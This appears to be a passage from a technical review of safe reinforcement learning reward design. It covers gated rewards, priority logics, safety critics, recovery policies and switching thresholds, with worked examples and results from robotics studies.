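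The lunar robot's reward also contains a factor for how close its body is to the target. The factor equals 1 within a set distance of the target and decays beyond it. If it kept rising as the robot got closer, the robot would walk up to the target and leave its arm no room to work. A safety gate with this shape treats all values above the threshold as equal, as a thresholded lexicographic order does, but still gives a gradual signal below it.

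### An excavator that is paid for speed only when accurate

*Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested a gated reward against an ungated one on a real machine. Its gate protects accuracy rather than safety, but the same mathematics would apply to a safety measure.

The task is to move an excavator's arm along a set path. A planner chooses the valve commands 25 times a second. Each time, using a learned model of the machine, it samples 3,000 command sequences covering the next 1.2 seconds, scores them with the reward, and applies the first command of the resulting plan.

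The path consists of $M$ reference points. At each step, the planner finds the closest point ahead and calculates $c^2$, a weighted squared error that combines joint angles and the position of the arm's end. Progress $\Delta\phi$ is the number of points the arm has advanced, divided by $M$, and the arm can advance at most $K$ points per step. The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{ungated}} = -c^2 + \rho\,\Delta\phi, \qquad r_{\text{gated}} = -c^2 + \rho\,\Delta\phi\; e^{-c^2/\sigma^2}.$$

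The weight $\rho$ scales the reward for progress, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the gate closes as the error grows. The error penalty $-c^2$ is outside the gate, so an arm far from the path still increases its reward by moving back toward it.

The break-even error is the largest error at which a step can score as well as standing still exactly on the path, which scores zero. To find it, set the reward to zero at the fastest possible progress, $\Delta\phi = K/M$. Without the gate, $c^2 = \rho K/M$, so

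$$\bar c_{\text{ungated}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho K}{M}}.$$

With the gate, the condition is $c^2 = (\rho K/M)\, e^{-c^2/\sigma^2}$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ and writing $y$ for $c^2/\sigma^2$ turns this into

$$y\,e^{y} = z, \qquad \text{where } z = \frac{\rho K}{M\sigma^2}.$$

The Lambert function $W$ is defined as the solution of such an equation: $W(z)$ is the number $y$ for which $y e^y = z$. Therefore

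$$\bar c_{\text{gated}} = \sigma \sqrt{W(z)}.$$

Canales and colleagues used $\sigma$ = 0.05 and $K$ = 7. Their standard path lasts six seconds at 25 steps per second, so $M$ is about 150.

| Progress weight $\rho$ | Break-even error, ungated | Break-even error, gated |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.103 |
| 160 | 2.73 | 0.124 |

When progress becomes ten times more valuable, the error worth accepting more than triples without the gate. With the gate it rises by only about a fifth, because $W$ grows roughly like a logarithm. At the gated break-even point for $\rho$ = 160, the arm receives 0.2 per cent of the progress reward.

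The designer still has to choose $\sigma$, and the result is sensitive to it. At $\rho$ = 160, doubling $\sigma$ to 0.1 raises the gated break-even error from 0.124 to 0.224. But $\sigma$ is easier to choose than $\rho$ because it describes how much error is tolerable, not how much accuracy a unit of speed is worth. Choosing $\sigma$ would be easier still if $c$ were a plain distance in metres.

Canales and colleagues compared the gated and ungated versions on an 11.5-ton Menzi Muck M445. They kept the learned model, the planner and the method of generating targets the same, removed the other penalties from the reward, and tried progress weights spanning two orders of magnitude. They scored each setting on 30 movements. At low weights, both versions were slow and precise. At higher weights, both sped up and approached similar speeds, but the ungated arm became less and less accurate. At $\rho$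 = 160 it cut across the paths, while the gated arm followed them at a comparable speed. For both versions, the 95th-percentile error closely followed the calculated break-even error, although the formulas had not been fitted to the data.

With the full reward and an hour of practice on the machine, the gated controller followed long paths at an average of 75 centimetres per second. Its mean error was 0.69 centimetres and its largest error was 4.0 centimetres. After only 20 minutes of practice, its mean error on standard paths was 1.4 centimetres and its largest was 15.5. For a worker standing beside the arm, the largest error matters more than the mean, and the gate doesn't limit it. Canales and colleagues leave collision-aware planning and explicit safety constraints to future work.

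The excavator's model of its own movements is separate from the reward, so the designer can add or change a gate without retraining the model. When Canales and colleagues tested every combination of model and reward, accuracy depended mainly on the reward the planner used, not the one used while the model was learning.

### Gates for safety, target and comfort

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar et al., 2021) builds a gated reward automatically from a list of requirements. Its method, HPRS, sorts the requirements into safety, target and comfort. In the main example, a car must never hit the walls (safety) and must complete a lap (target). The five comfort requirements are to stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently, and change commands smoothly.

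Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, and the others fall gradually with the size of the violation. HPRS multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in the higher classes and adds up the results. With one requirement per class, scored $S$, $T$ and $C$, the total is

$$\Psi = S + ST + STC.$$

For a safe car halfway round the track with a comfort score of 0.8, $\Psi$ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If it hits a wall, $\Psi$ is 0. Oddly, comfort counts for almost nothing at the start of a lap and fully at the end, because $T$ is the fraction of the lap completed.

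$\Psi$ is a potential, like the one in the low-impact work, so the agent receives the change in $\Psi$ at each step. It also receives a base reward of 1 when it reaches the target, and the episode ends if it violates a safety requirement. Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, adding the changes in $\Psi$ does not change the optimal policy.

This property is useful for speeding up learning, but it also means that the gate doesn't affect which policy is optimal. That depends only on the base reward, which is given only for reaching the target. The theorem therefore doesn't ensure that safety comes first, since a car that crashes on half its runs and completes the other half gets more base reward than one that never crashes and never finishes.

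In practice the gate may have more effect than the theorem implies, because the 2021 experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which the proof doesn't cover. With that discount factor, each step in effect adds about 1 per cent of the current $\Psi$ to the return, so a safe, comfortable car keeps earning a little extra reward.

Berducci and colleagues compared policies trained with HPRS to those trained with other rewards, using 50 random episodes per policy. The table gives the percentage of episodes that were safe and reached the target. One weighted sum gave all requirements equal weight, and the other gave the most weight to safety, less to the target, and the least to comfort.

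| Task | HPRS | Weighted sum, equal weights | Weighted sum, safety highest | Expert-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 73 | 69 | 75 | 74 |
| Following another car | 99 | 73 | 81 | 97 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 91 | 91 | 91 | 72 |
| Two-legged walking | 96 | 40 | 43 | 99 |
| Two-legged walking over obstacles | 85 | 3 | 3 | 29 |

HPRS was the only reward that came close to the best on every task. But a weighted sum did just as well on two of the five tasks, and Berducci and colleagues tried only two sets of weights, so better weights might have closed the gap on some of the other three.

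They also trained cars without the comfort requirements. Adding these requirements raised the share of time with smooth commands from 32 to 70 per cent and the share below the maximum speed from 36 to 99 per cent, but lowered the share above the minimum speed from 89 to 48 per cent. HPRS does not rank the comfort requirements, so they trade off against each other as they would in a weighted sum.

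*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), an extended version, covers eight simulated tasks with up to seven requirements each, as well as successful drives with one-tenth-scale cars on a real track. According to the paper, the method depends on scores that change gradually, which may not be available in systems that jump between states.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) removes safety from $\Psi$ and makes it a constraint, while the product still ranks the target above comfort. This fits the theorem better, because the constraint changes which policies are acceptable and the shaping only has to help the agent find a good one.

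### Priorities inside an average

In HPRS a low-ranked score never affects the weight of a higher one. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, use a softer rule. They score each objective's fulfilment from 0 to 1 and combine the scores with a power mean,

$$\mu_p(f_1, \dots, f_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 0.$$

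At $p = 0$ the power mean is the geometric mean, and as $p$ becomes more negative it approaches the lowest score. If any score is zero, the result is zero, so a perfect task score can't make up for a complete failure on safety.

To lower an objective's priority, the designer adds an offset $\delta$, which for positive values replaces the score $f$ with $(f + \delta)/(1 + \delta)$. Suppose $p = 0$ and the task score has an offset of 0.5. The combined score is

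$$u = \sqrt{f_{\text{safe}} \cdot \frac{f_{\text{task}} + 0.5}{1.5}}.$$

If both scores are 0.2, a small improvement in safety raises $u$ 3.5 times as much as an equal improvement in the task. This advantage disappears when $f_{\text{safe}}$ reaches $f_{\text{task}} + 0.5$, which is 0.7 here. The offset therefore acts as a soft threshold that moves with the task score. Since $u$ is still an average, a large enough gain in the task can compensate for a loss of safety.

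El Mabsout and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can go. If the power mean of $n$ scores is $y$, no score is below

$$\big(n(y^p - 1) + 1\big)^{1/p}.$$

With two objectives, $p = -2$ and $y = 0.9$, this gives a minimum of about 0.83. (The paper's worked example gives 0.38, which doesn't match the formula.) The scores are action values rescaled to between 0 and 1, so each is a discounted average over future steps. A safety score of 0.83 could come from an agent that is slightly unsafe all the time or from one that is completely unsafe 17 per cent of the time, after discounting.

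In a spacecraft-landing task, the method reached the target score after 20,000 steps, while CrossQ, a recent algorithm designed for fast learning, took 36,000. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the method took 27,400 steps and CrossQ took 66,600. When El Mabsout and colleagues trained the hopper without the logic, it often earned about 1,000 points by standing still. The logic gives standing still a score of only 0.000038 because it requires every part of the body to move forward.

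The hopper's formula contains no offsets, so its success supports multiplying the objectives together but isn't evidence for ranking them. The landing task used offsets, with fuel economy ranked last, but it was scored on the environment's ordinary reward. El Mabsout and colleagues also report that their algorithm reaches lower final performance than other methods, and that overestimated action values can disrupt the priorities. A safety score that is too high makes the agent turn to the task too soon.

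### Gates in a chain

Some tasks have stages that require opposite behaviour. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026), a simulated spacecraft has to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The arms should stay still during the approach and then press on opposite faces of the debris.

The first gate, $g_p$, depends on the distance $d$ to the debris:

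$$g_p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.55 - d)/0.03}},$$

with distances in metres. It is about 0.03 at 0.65 metres and 0.97 at 0.45 metres, where the spacecraft should stop. The reward for keeping the arms still is multiplied by $1 - g_p$ and the reward for following the debris's faces by $g_p$, so the arms are never paid fully for both.

A second gate, $g_c$, measures the quality of the grip. Each arm contributes up to half of the gate's maximum value, depending on how firmly it presses and how close it is to the centre of the face. An arm 10 centimetres off centre counts for 37 per cent of a centred one. Both gates multiply the reward for stopping the rotation, so the spacecraft can't earn that reward by nudging the debris with one arm. It also has to come close before it can grip properly.

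Gating the reward doesn't rule out every shortcut. The spacecraft earns reward for reducing its distance to the debris, which it can do by flying closer or by pulling the debris in with its arms. Pulling takes less effort because the debris may weigh as little as 15 kilograms, while the spacecraft's body weighs 150. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore also multiply the arm commands by $g_p$, so the arms can barely move until the spacecraft is near the debris. Like Balogh's veto, this removes the option instead of making it less attractive.

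They trained versions with and without these gates and ran each 1,000 times. Manoeuvring effort here is the total change in velocity that the thrusters produce.

| Version | Success | Manoeuvring effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both gates | 99.5% | 0.045 m/s |
| Reward gate only | 97.3% | 0.189 m/s |
| Action gate only | 92.1% | 0.727 m/s |
| Neither | 54.6% | 0.707 m/s |

Either gate alone made capture fairly reliable, but only the reward gate made it efficient. The main results come from a single trained policy, so the smaller differences in success could be partly due to luck in training. There has been no test on hardware.

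These gates put the stages of one task in order. The limits on contact force and collisions are separate constraints.

### Safe now, unsafe earlier

A gate that checks each step separately doesn't give safety priority over a whole episode. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 steps and earns 1 per step once it has arrived. A shortcut takes 5 steps, all of them unsafe, and each unsafe step earns −1. A safe detour takes 30 steps. The shortcut earns 90 in total and the detour earns 70, so a robot that maximizes total reward takes the unsafe route.

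| Route | Gate on each step | Gate on the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 95 − 5 = 90 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Detour | 70 | 70 |

The per-step gate closes during the 5 unsafe steps, when the robot has no task reward to lose. By the time the robot arrives, it is safe again and the gate is open. The designer therefore still needs a trade-off weight. To make the detour score higher than the unsafe route, the designer would have to raise the penalty for an unsafe step above 5, or above 50 if the task reward rises tenfold.

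A trajectory-wide gate pays the task reward only if every step was safe:

$$G = -\sum_t c_t + \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_t c_t = 0\Big] \sum_t r_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the safety cost and $r_t$ the task reward at step $t$. The detour now wins however high the task reward is. The agent needs an augmented state that records whether it has already been unsafe. Learning is also harder. If an untrained robot has a 5 per cent chance of an unsafe step each time, only 0.6 per cent of its 100-step episodes are clean, so it hardly ever sees any task reward.

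Both studies by Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use a compromise called Constraints as Terminations. Each violation removes a fraction $\delta$ of the current reward and all later rewards, and the reductions compound. If each of the five unsafe steps on the shortcut has $\delta$ = 0.25, the robot keeps $0.75^5$, or 24 per cent, of its later reward. Ignoring the separate safety penalties, it earns 22.5 on the shortcut and 70 on the detour. A tenfold increase in reward makes these 225 and 700, so the detour still earns more.

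The result depends on $\delta$, which is smaller for milder violations. At $\delta$ = 0.01, the shortcut earns about 90 and wins again. In the lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy will generally violate such soft constraints to some extent when the extra reward is large enough. For hard constraints, such as falling over, they set $\delta$ to 1, which closes the gate for the rest of the episode.

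In the satellite study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found another problem with how this method calculates $\delta$. It divides each violation by roughly the largest recent violation of the same constraint. While gripping the debris, the spacecraft's body should move no faster than 0.01 metres per second, but during the approach it travels at about 0.1. The approach therefore sets the divisor at 0.09, and exceeding the limit by 0.01 during the grip reduces the reward by only about 3 per cent.

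They solved this with two constraints, a loose speed limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact. This raised the penalty for the same violation to about 50 per cent, partly because they also doubled the maximum $\delta$. The tight constraint has a hard gate because a smooth one would let through some of the large approach speeds and distort the scale again. With a single constraint whose limit switched at contact, only 23.8 per cent of trials succeeded.

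Even the trajectory-wide gate doesn't give safety strict priority when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the shortcut is safe 90 per cent of the time and has its 5 unsafe steps otherwise. Its expected return is 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 5 = 85, which beats the detour's 70. The robot will take the shortcut as long as the chance of an unsafe run is below 25 per cent, which is far more risk than most designers would accept. Higher rewards barely change this threshold. The strict order in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* avoids the problem by comparing the probability of safety first, which a single gated reward doesn't do.

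### Penalties do not belong behind a gate

Many task rewards include penalties, such as those for time or energy use. A gate that multiplies the whole task reward also removes these penalties when it closes, which can give the agent a reason to enter unsafe states.

Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 per step until it finishes its delivery. In a danger zone, the gate closes and removes this penalty, leaving only a danger penalty of 0.5 per step. Over a 100-step episode, a robot that has not yet learned to complete the delivery loses 100 outside the zone and 50 inside it, so it learns to stay in the danger zone.

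Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues identify the same problem in Constraints as Terminations. If the reward is a task term $r^+$ minus a penalty $\lambda\psi$, a violation changes it to

$$(1 - \delta)\,r^+ - (1 - \delta)\,\lambda\psi.$$

The penalty shrinks along with the task term. On their lunar robot, the penalised quantities tend to be high when the constrained ones are. Power consumption, for instance, rises with joint force and speed, both of which have limits. Exceeding those limits reduces the robot's power penalty, and at $\delta = 1$ the penalty is zero.

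Their remedy is to make every gated term non-negative. Instead of subtracting $\lambda\psi$, they add a reward

$$e^{-\psi/\mu},$$

which is 1 when $\psi$ is zero and falls towards 0 as $\psi$ grows, with $\mu$ setting the scale. Closing the gate can then only take reward away. In the danger-zone example, the robot would earn a small positive amount per step outside the zone and lose 0.5 inside it, so it would stay out. HPRS and Fulfillment Priority Logic already follow this rule, since all their scores lie between 0 and 1.

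The non-negative version can cause a different problem in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. Rewarding every efficient step encourages the robot to delay finishing, whereas a per-step penalty encourages it to finish quickly. The lunar robot gains nothing by delaying because it holds its target position for the rest of the episode. For a delivery that ends on arrival, the designer can keep the per-step penalty and leave it outside the gate, as Canales and colleagues did with the excavator's error penalty. The robot then loses 1.5 per step in the danger zone instead of 0.5, so it has no incentive to stay there.

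## Detecting near-failure states and suppressing other goals there

Suppose the delivery robot's gate closes when a person is less than 1 metre away. The robot is moving at $v$ = 2 metres per second and can brake at $a$ = 1 metre per second squared, so it needs $v^2/2a$ = 2 metres to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can when the gate closes, it hits the person at about 1.4 metres per second. To prevent the accident, the gate has to close earlier, in a near-failure state, which is a state where a violation is likely or soon unavoidable unless the agent acts to prevent it.

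The same problem arises without any physics. In one situation in Balogh's simulated world, a thirsty person must get water within two steps, and the only water is poisoned. If the network spends the first step on its own task, it harms nobody during that step, but it no longer has time to replace the water and serve it. It can then only serve poisoned water or miss the deadline. A gate that scores only immediate harm gives the delay a perfect 1, while a gate with lookahead gives it 0.2, the score for a missed deadline, and permits only replacing the water at once. When Balogh removed the lookahead, the network caused avoidable harm.

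An emergency stop doesn't always help. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) studies two simulated machines, a small drone and a cart that balances a pole. Either machine soon fails if it does nothing, so it needs a safety policy that restores balance, and the policy must take over while recovery is still possible.

### Turning a state into a risk estimate

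The simplest warning signal is the distance to a limit. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues score each quantity that has a limit from −1 at the middle of its range to 0 at the limit, and use the highest score. The cart's track extends 2.4 metres to each side, so a cart 1.8 metres from the centre scores −0.25 for its position.

Even a signal as simple as the distance to the nearest hazard can help an agent learn. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into water. An ordinary agent learned to expect low returns everywhere, moved back and forth between two squares and never reached the goal. An agent that also received its distance to the nearest water explored much more of the grid.

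But a score based on distance alone is the same whether a cart at 1.8 metres is rolling towards the end of the track or away from it. Time to collision accounts for speed by dividing the gap by the closing speed. A designer can turn this into a risk score by dividing the stopping distance by the gap. At a ratio of 1, the robot has to brake immediately.

| Gap to a standing person | Speed towards them | Time to collision | Stopping distance ÷ gap |
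|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.5 m/s | 8 s | 0.03 |
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 s | 0.5 |
| 1 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 |
| 0.2 m | 0 m/s | none | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness. A robot standing 20 centimetres from someone gets a perfect score, although the person only has to lean over to touch it.

Both signals need someone to know in advance what the danger is and how to measure it. A safety critic instead learns from experience to estimate the future violations that follow a given state and action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one to satisfy

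$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ = 1, the result is the probability of ever having a violation. With a smaller $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, violations further in the future count for less, so the estimate combines how likely a violation is with how soon it will come.

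The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ affects how much warning a threshold gives. A collision certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, so the critic flags a certain collision five steps ahead (0.33) but not six (0.26). In a maze they used 0.5 and 0.15, which gives only two steps of warning. A value of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ close to 1 gives more warning, but they found that high risk estimates then spread over so much of the map that the critic barely distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

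The critic also needs examples of violations to learn from. Thananjeyan and colleagues drove their simulated robots into obstacles on purpose before training began. For the navigation task, this produced 8,000 recorded steps, of which 455 were violations.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use a critic to estimate how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the machine back to balance. The safety policy earns 1 for each balanced step, so if it needs $T$ steps to get there, its return is $x = \gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. Solving for $T$ gives

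$$T = \frac{\ln\big((1-\gamma)\,x\big)}{\ln \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a return of 50 means the machine is about 69 steps from balance. To be cautious, the method averages the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes.

The machine cannot recover from some states, so their true $T$ is infinite. But a neural network's output changes smoothly from state to state, so it tends to give a finite $T$ to unrecoverable states that resemble recoverable ones. A second critic therefore predicts how close the machine will come to a limit while it recovers. If the predicted score is above −0.1, the machine counts as at maximum risk, regardless of $T$.

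### A different order in each group of states

An agent that can recognise dangerous states can use a different priority order in them. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, divide the states into groups and give each group its own lexicographic order. Their example is a car that can drive itself only on main roads. While the driver is alert, the car puts minimising travel time ahead of minimising the effort of manual driving. When the driver is tired, minimising effort comes first, so the car takes a longer route on which it can drive itself.

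They also allow a tolerance, set to 10 seconds of travel time in the experiments. This tolerance limits the total loss, so each decision can use only a small part of it.

A single weighted sum can't always reproduce such a policy. Wray and colleagues construct an example with two objectives whose weights add up to 1. The required behaviour is optimal in one pair of states only if the first weight is 1/3, and in another pair only if it is 2/3, so no single weighting works for both.

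The obvious design for a safety gate, with safety first in near-failure states and the task first everywhere else, can leave an agent moving back and forth without finishing its task. Suppose the delivery robot's shortest route crosses a crowded square. The robot enters the square because the task comes first outside it, then backs out because safety comes first inside. It keeps repeating this and never delivers anything.

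In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) found such cycles in three simulated tasks. Their algorithm checks whether the robot can reach its goal from every state. If it can't, the algorithm keeps the behaviour of the higher-ranked groups fixed and replans the lower-ranked groups to account for it. The delivery robot would then plan a route around the square. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

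| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wray and colleagues' method, adapted | 39 | 28 | 89 |
| Separate plans joined together | 88 | 83 | 95 |
| Joined plans with cycles repaired | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cycles repaired, groups inferred from ten demonstrations | 97 | 96 | 63 |

On a real wheeled robot, the joined plans failed completely without the repair. The repair assumes that a cycle-free policy exists under the given ranking. If the crowded square blocks the only road and the safety objective always sends the robot back, no new plan for the other streets will get it across. The robot must also identify which group it is in, as the last row of the table shows.

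*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn its own state-dependent weights for achievement, energy and safety by training it to survive as long as possible. The agent put energy first early on and could turn to achievement once there was no more energy to collect. With this method, the designer does not have to write the priority orders by hand. But the agent learns to weight safety only as much as helps it survive, which does not protect anyone else.

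### Handing control to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues use two separate policies. The task policy is trained only for reward and the recovery policy only to reduce risk. At each step the task policy proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, and the robot executes

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon, \\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

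This is a hard gate on control. The robot never executes a task action whose estimated risk is above $\varepsilon$, however high the task reward. The value of $\varepsilon$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.35, depending on the task.

The task policy has to learn what happens after its proposals, even when the robot takes a different action. Suppose it proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot left. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the outcome under the action "drive at the wall", so the task policy learns that this proposal leads to a left turn. When they recorded the executed action instead, the robot rarely completed its task.

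The Recovery RL paper measured performance as the number of successes divided by the number of violations. On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times better on a real surgical robot arm. The ratio makes doubling the successes roughly as good as halving the violations, which is inconsistent with a strict safety priority. However, Recovery RL was also among the safest methods in every simulated task when violations were counted separately.

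Its remaining violations show how a near-failure gate can fail. With a recovery policy trained directly from experience, the robot was in recovery mode in 83 per cent of maze violations and 95 per cent of violations in a task where it had to pull out a block without toppling others. But the surgical robot was never in recovery mode when a violation happened, so the critic had missed the danger every time.

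Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging because a robot that detects danger but can't escape could call a human for help. That works only if the call comes early enough, since a human called one step before the collision can't do any better than the robot. They acknowledge that their count doesn't separate poor recoveries from those that started too late.

When the switch should happen depends on whose behaviour the critic predicts. In Recovery RL, the critic predicts the risk of the two policies acting together, so an error-prone task policy makes more states look dangerous. *RECREG* (2026) instead estimates whether the backup policy could keep the agent safe from the current state, and lets the task policy act as long as it could. This gives the task policy more freedom, but the agent then relies heavily on the backup policy being as good as estimated.

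*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler trigger. Its simulated walking robots hand control to a recovery policy when their height and tilt are too far from a normal standing position. The permitted distance grows during training. Handing over control can corrupt learning, because an ordinary policy-gradient method such as PPO treats the recovery policy's actions as the main policy's own. *SafeExplorer* therefore leaves the recovery policy's steps out of the policy update but still counts their consequences in the return.

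Compared with ordinary PPO, Daneshmand and colleagues' method reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots, and earned at least as much reward. The hardest case was Ant, a four-legged robot, for which 8.7 per cent of recoveries ended in a fall. The method still reached the target reward in all ten training runs, while none of the five comparison methods reached it in any run. These results depend on already having a working recovery policy, which the researchers trained separately in simulation.

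A robot with a good recovery policy may never learn to avoid near-failure states by itself. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore also train the main policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only on successful recoveries.

### Suppressing the task as risk rises

A CMDP limits the average cost over all runs, which can hide a rare but very dangerous situation. Suppose the delivery robot comes to an icy hill in 1 per cent of its runs and crashes there half the time. If it never crashes anywhere else, its overall crash probability is 0.005, well within a limit of 0.01. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, apply the limit to every situation that the policy can reach:

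$$Q_i(s,a) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every constraint } i \text{ and every reachable } (s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is the safety critic's estimate for constraint $i$. On the icy hill the risk is 0.5, so the robot fails.

Taken literally, this constraint rules out every policy with any chance of crashing whenever the limit is below 1. The risk estimate includes the current state, so a state in which a crash is happening has a risk of at least 1, and any policy that might crash can reach such a state. A limit of 0.01 therefore rules out the same policies as a limit of zero.

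The training method, Objective Suppression, is more forgiving. Zhou and colleagues start from a hard switch. If a violation happens later in a run, the agent learns from that step only how to reduce risk, and otherwise it learns only how to earn task reward. This makes learning noisy, because a single accident changes the lesson of every step before it. They therefore replace the switch with a smooth gate based on the summed risk $R = \sum_i Q_i$. Each update moves the policy towards actions with a high value of

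$$e^{-\kappa R}\,Q_{\text{task}} - \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^2,$$

where $Q_{\text{task}}$ is the task's action value, $w_i$ is a fixed weight for each constraint and $\kappa$ sets how strongly risk suppresses the task.

| Summed risk $R$ | Task factor, $\kappa$ = 1 | Task factor, $\kappa$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The factor never reaches zero, so a large enough task value can still outweigh the risk. If the task value rises tenfold, the summed risk has to rise by about 2.3 at $\kappa$ = 1, or 0.77 at $\kappa$ = 3, to return the task term to its original value. The formula also doesn't enforce the limit $\varepsilon$. Zhou and colleagues derive the formula as an approximate solution to the constrained problem, assuming that $\varepsilon$ is small, but they don't adjust the weights to make every state meet the limit.

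Suppression was added to Recovery RL and tested on two simulated tasks. In one, the Ant robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. In the other, Safe Bench, a car had to follow a route without colliding or leaving its lane.

| Task | Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses or lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Weighted penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Ant | Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
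| Ant | Suppression, $\kappa$ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| Ant | Suppression, $\kappa$ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 |
| Safe Bench | Weighted penalty | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Safe Bench | Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Safe Bench | Suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

On Safe Bench, suppression cut collisions by two thirds compared with Recovery RL, but it also cut task reward by a third, which Zhou and colleagues call a small decrease. The reward is for progress along the route, so some of the drop in collisions may come from driving less. Dividing collisions by reward roughly corrects for this, and suppression still halves the rate. The comparison uses only three training runs per method, and Recovery RL's results varied widely between runs.

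The Ant results are harder to explain. The robot had fewer collisions at $\kappa$ = 1 than at $\kappa$ = 3, even though a higher $\kappa$ suppresses the task more and should make the robot safer. It also earned less reward at $\kappa$ = 1. One possible reason is that it collapsed more often at that setting, and a robot on the ground doesn't walk into obstacles. Zhou and colleagues did see recovery policies that collapsed in front of obstacles when the weight on collapsing was too low. A designer therefore can't assume that raising $\kappa$ will make the robot safer.

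Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant on thousands of miles of recorded real driving. Compared with Recovery RL alone, it reduced the collision rate by 2 per cent and harsh braking by 38 per cent. They then deployed it on real vehicles and reported similar performance, but gave no figures.

Some later work keeps the hard switch but tries to make it less noisy. In *SteinGate* (2026), each training update either raises reward or restores safety, depending on whether the policy's result on a safety test is above a threshold. The test uses the distribution of costs rather than the cost at a single step, so one unlucky step is unlikely to flip the switch. The update never adds the reward and safety gradients together, so task reward can't outweigh safety within an update.

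### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving recovery

A hard switch can flip back and forth when the agent is near the threshold. Suppose the delivery robot goes into recovery when its risk exceeds 0.30, each task step raises the risk by 0.02, and each recovery step lowers it by 0.02. From 0.29, a task step takes the risk to 0.31, a recovery step brings it back to 0.29, and the robot changes direction at every step. On a real machine, this causes jerky movement and wears the motors.

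The usual fix is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving recovery. If the robot enters recovery above 0.30 and leaves it below 0.10, it spends 11 steps moving away from the danger and then 11 steps returning. It switches once every 11 steps instead of every step, but it still goes back and forth and makes no progress unless the task policy finds another route.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested this on the cart and pole, measuring risk as the number of steps needed to regain balance. With both thresholds at 30, the cart never failed but reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but failed far too often. Entering recovery at 70 and leaving at 30 gave the best compromise. On the drone, however, equal thresholds were safest, and separate ones seemed to make the flight less stable, so a designer can't assume that a gap between the thresholds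 will help.

A gap between the thresholds also doesn't help if the safety policy takes over too late. With thresholds of 70 and 30, the cart failed only while the safety policy was in control. The critics' estimates had usually differed widely before a failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. The number of failures depended heavily on how well the safety policy was trained. The cart never failed with one safety policy but failed more than 25 times in a single run with another.

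Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggested using this disagreement as a warning signal. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training real robots, similarly switches to the recovery policy if the proposed action's risk or the critic's uncertainty about it is too high. The task policy regains control only when both are acceptable.

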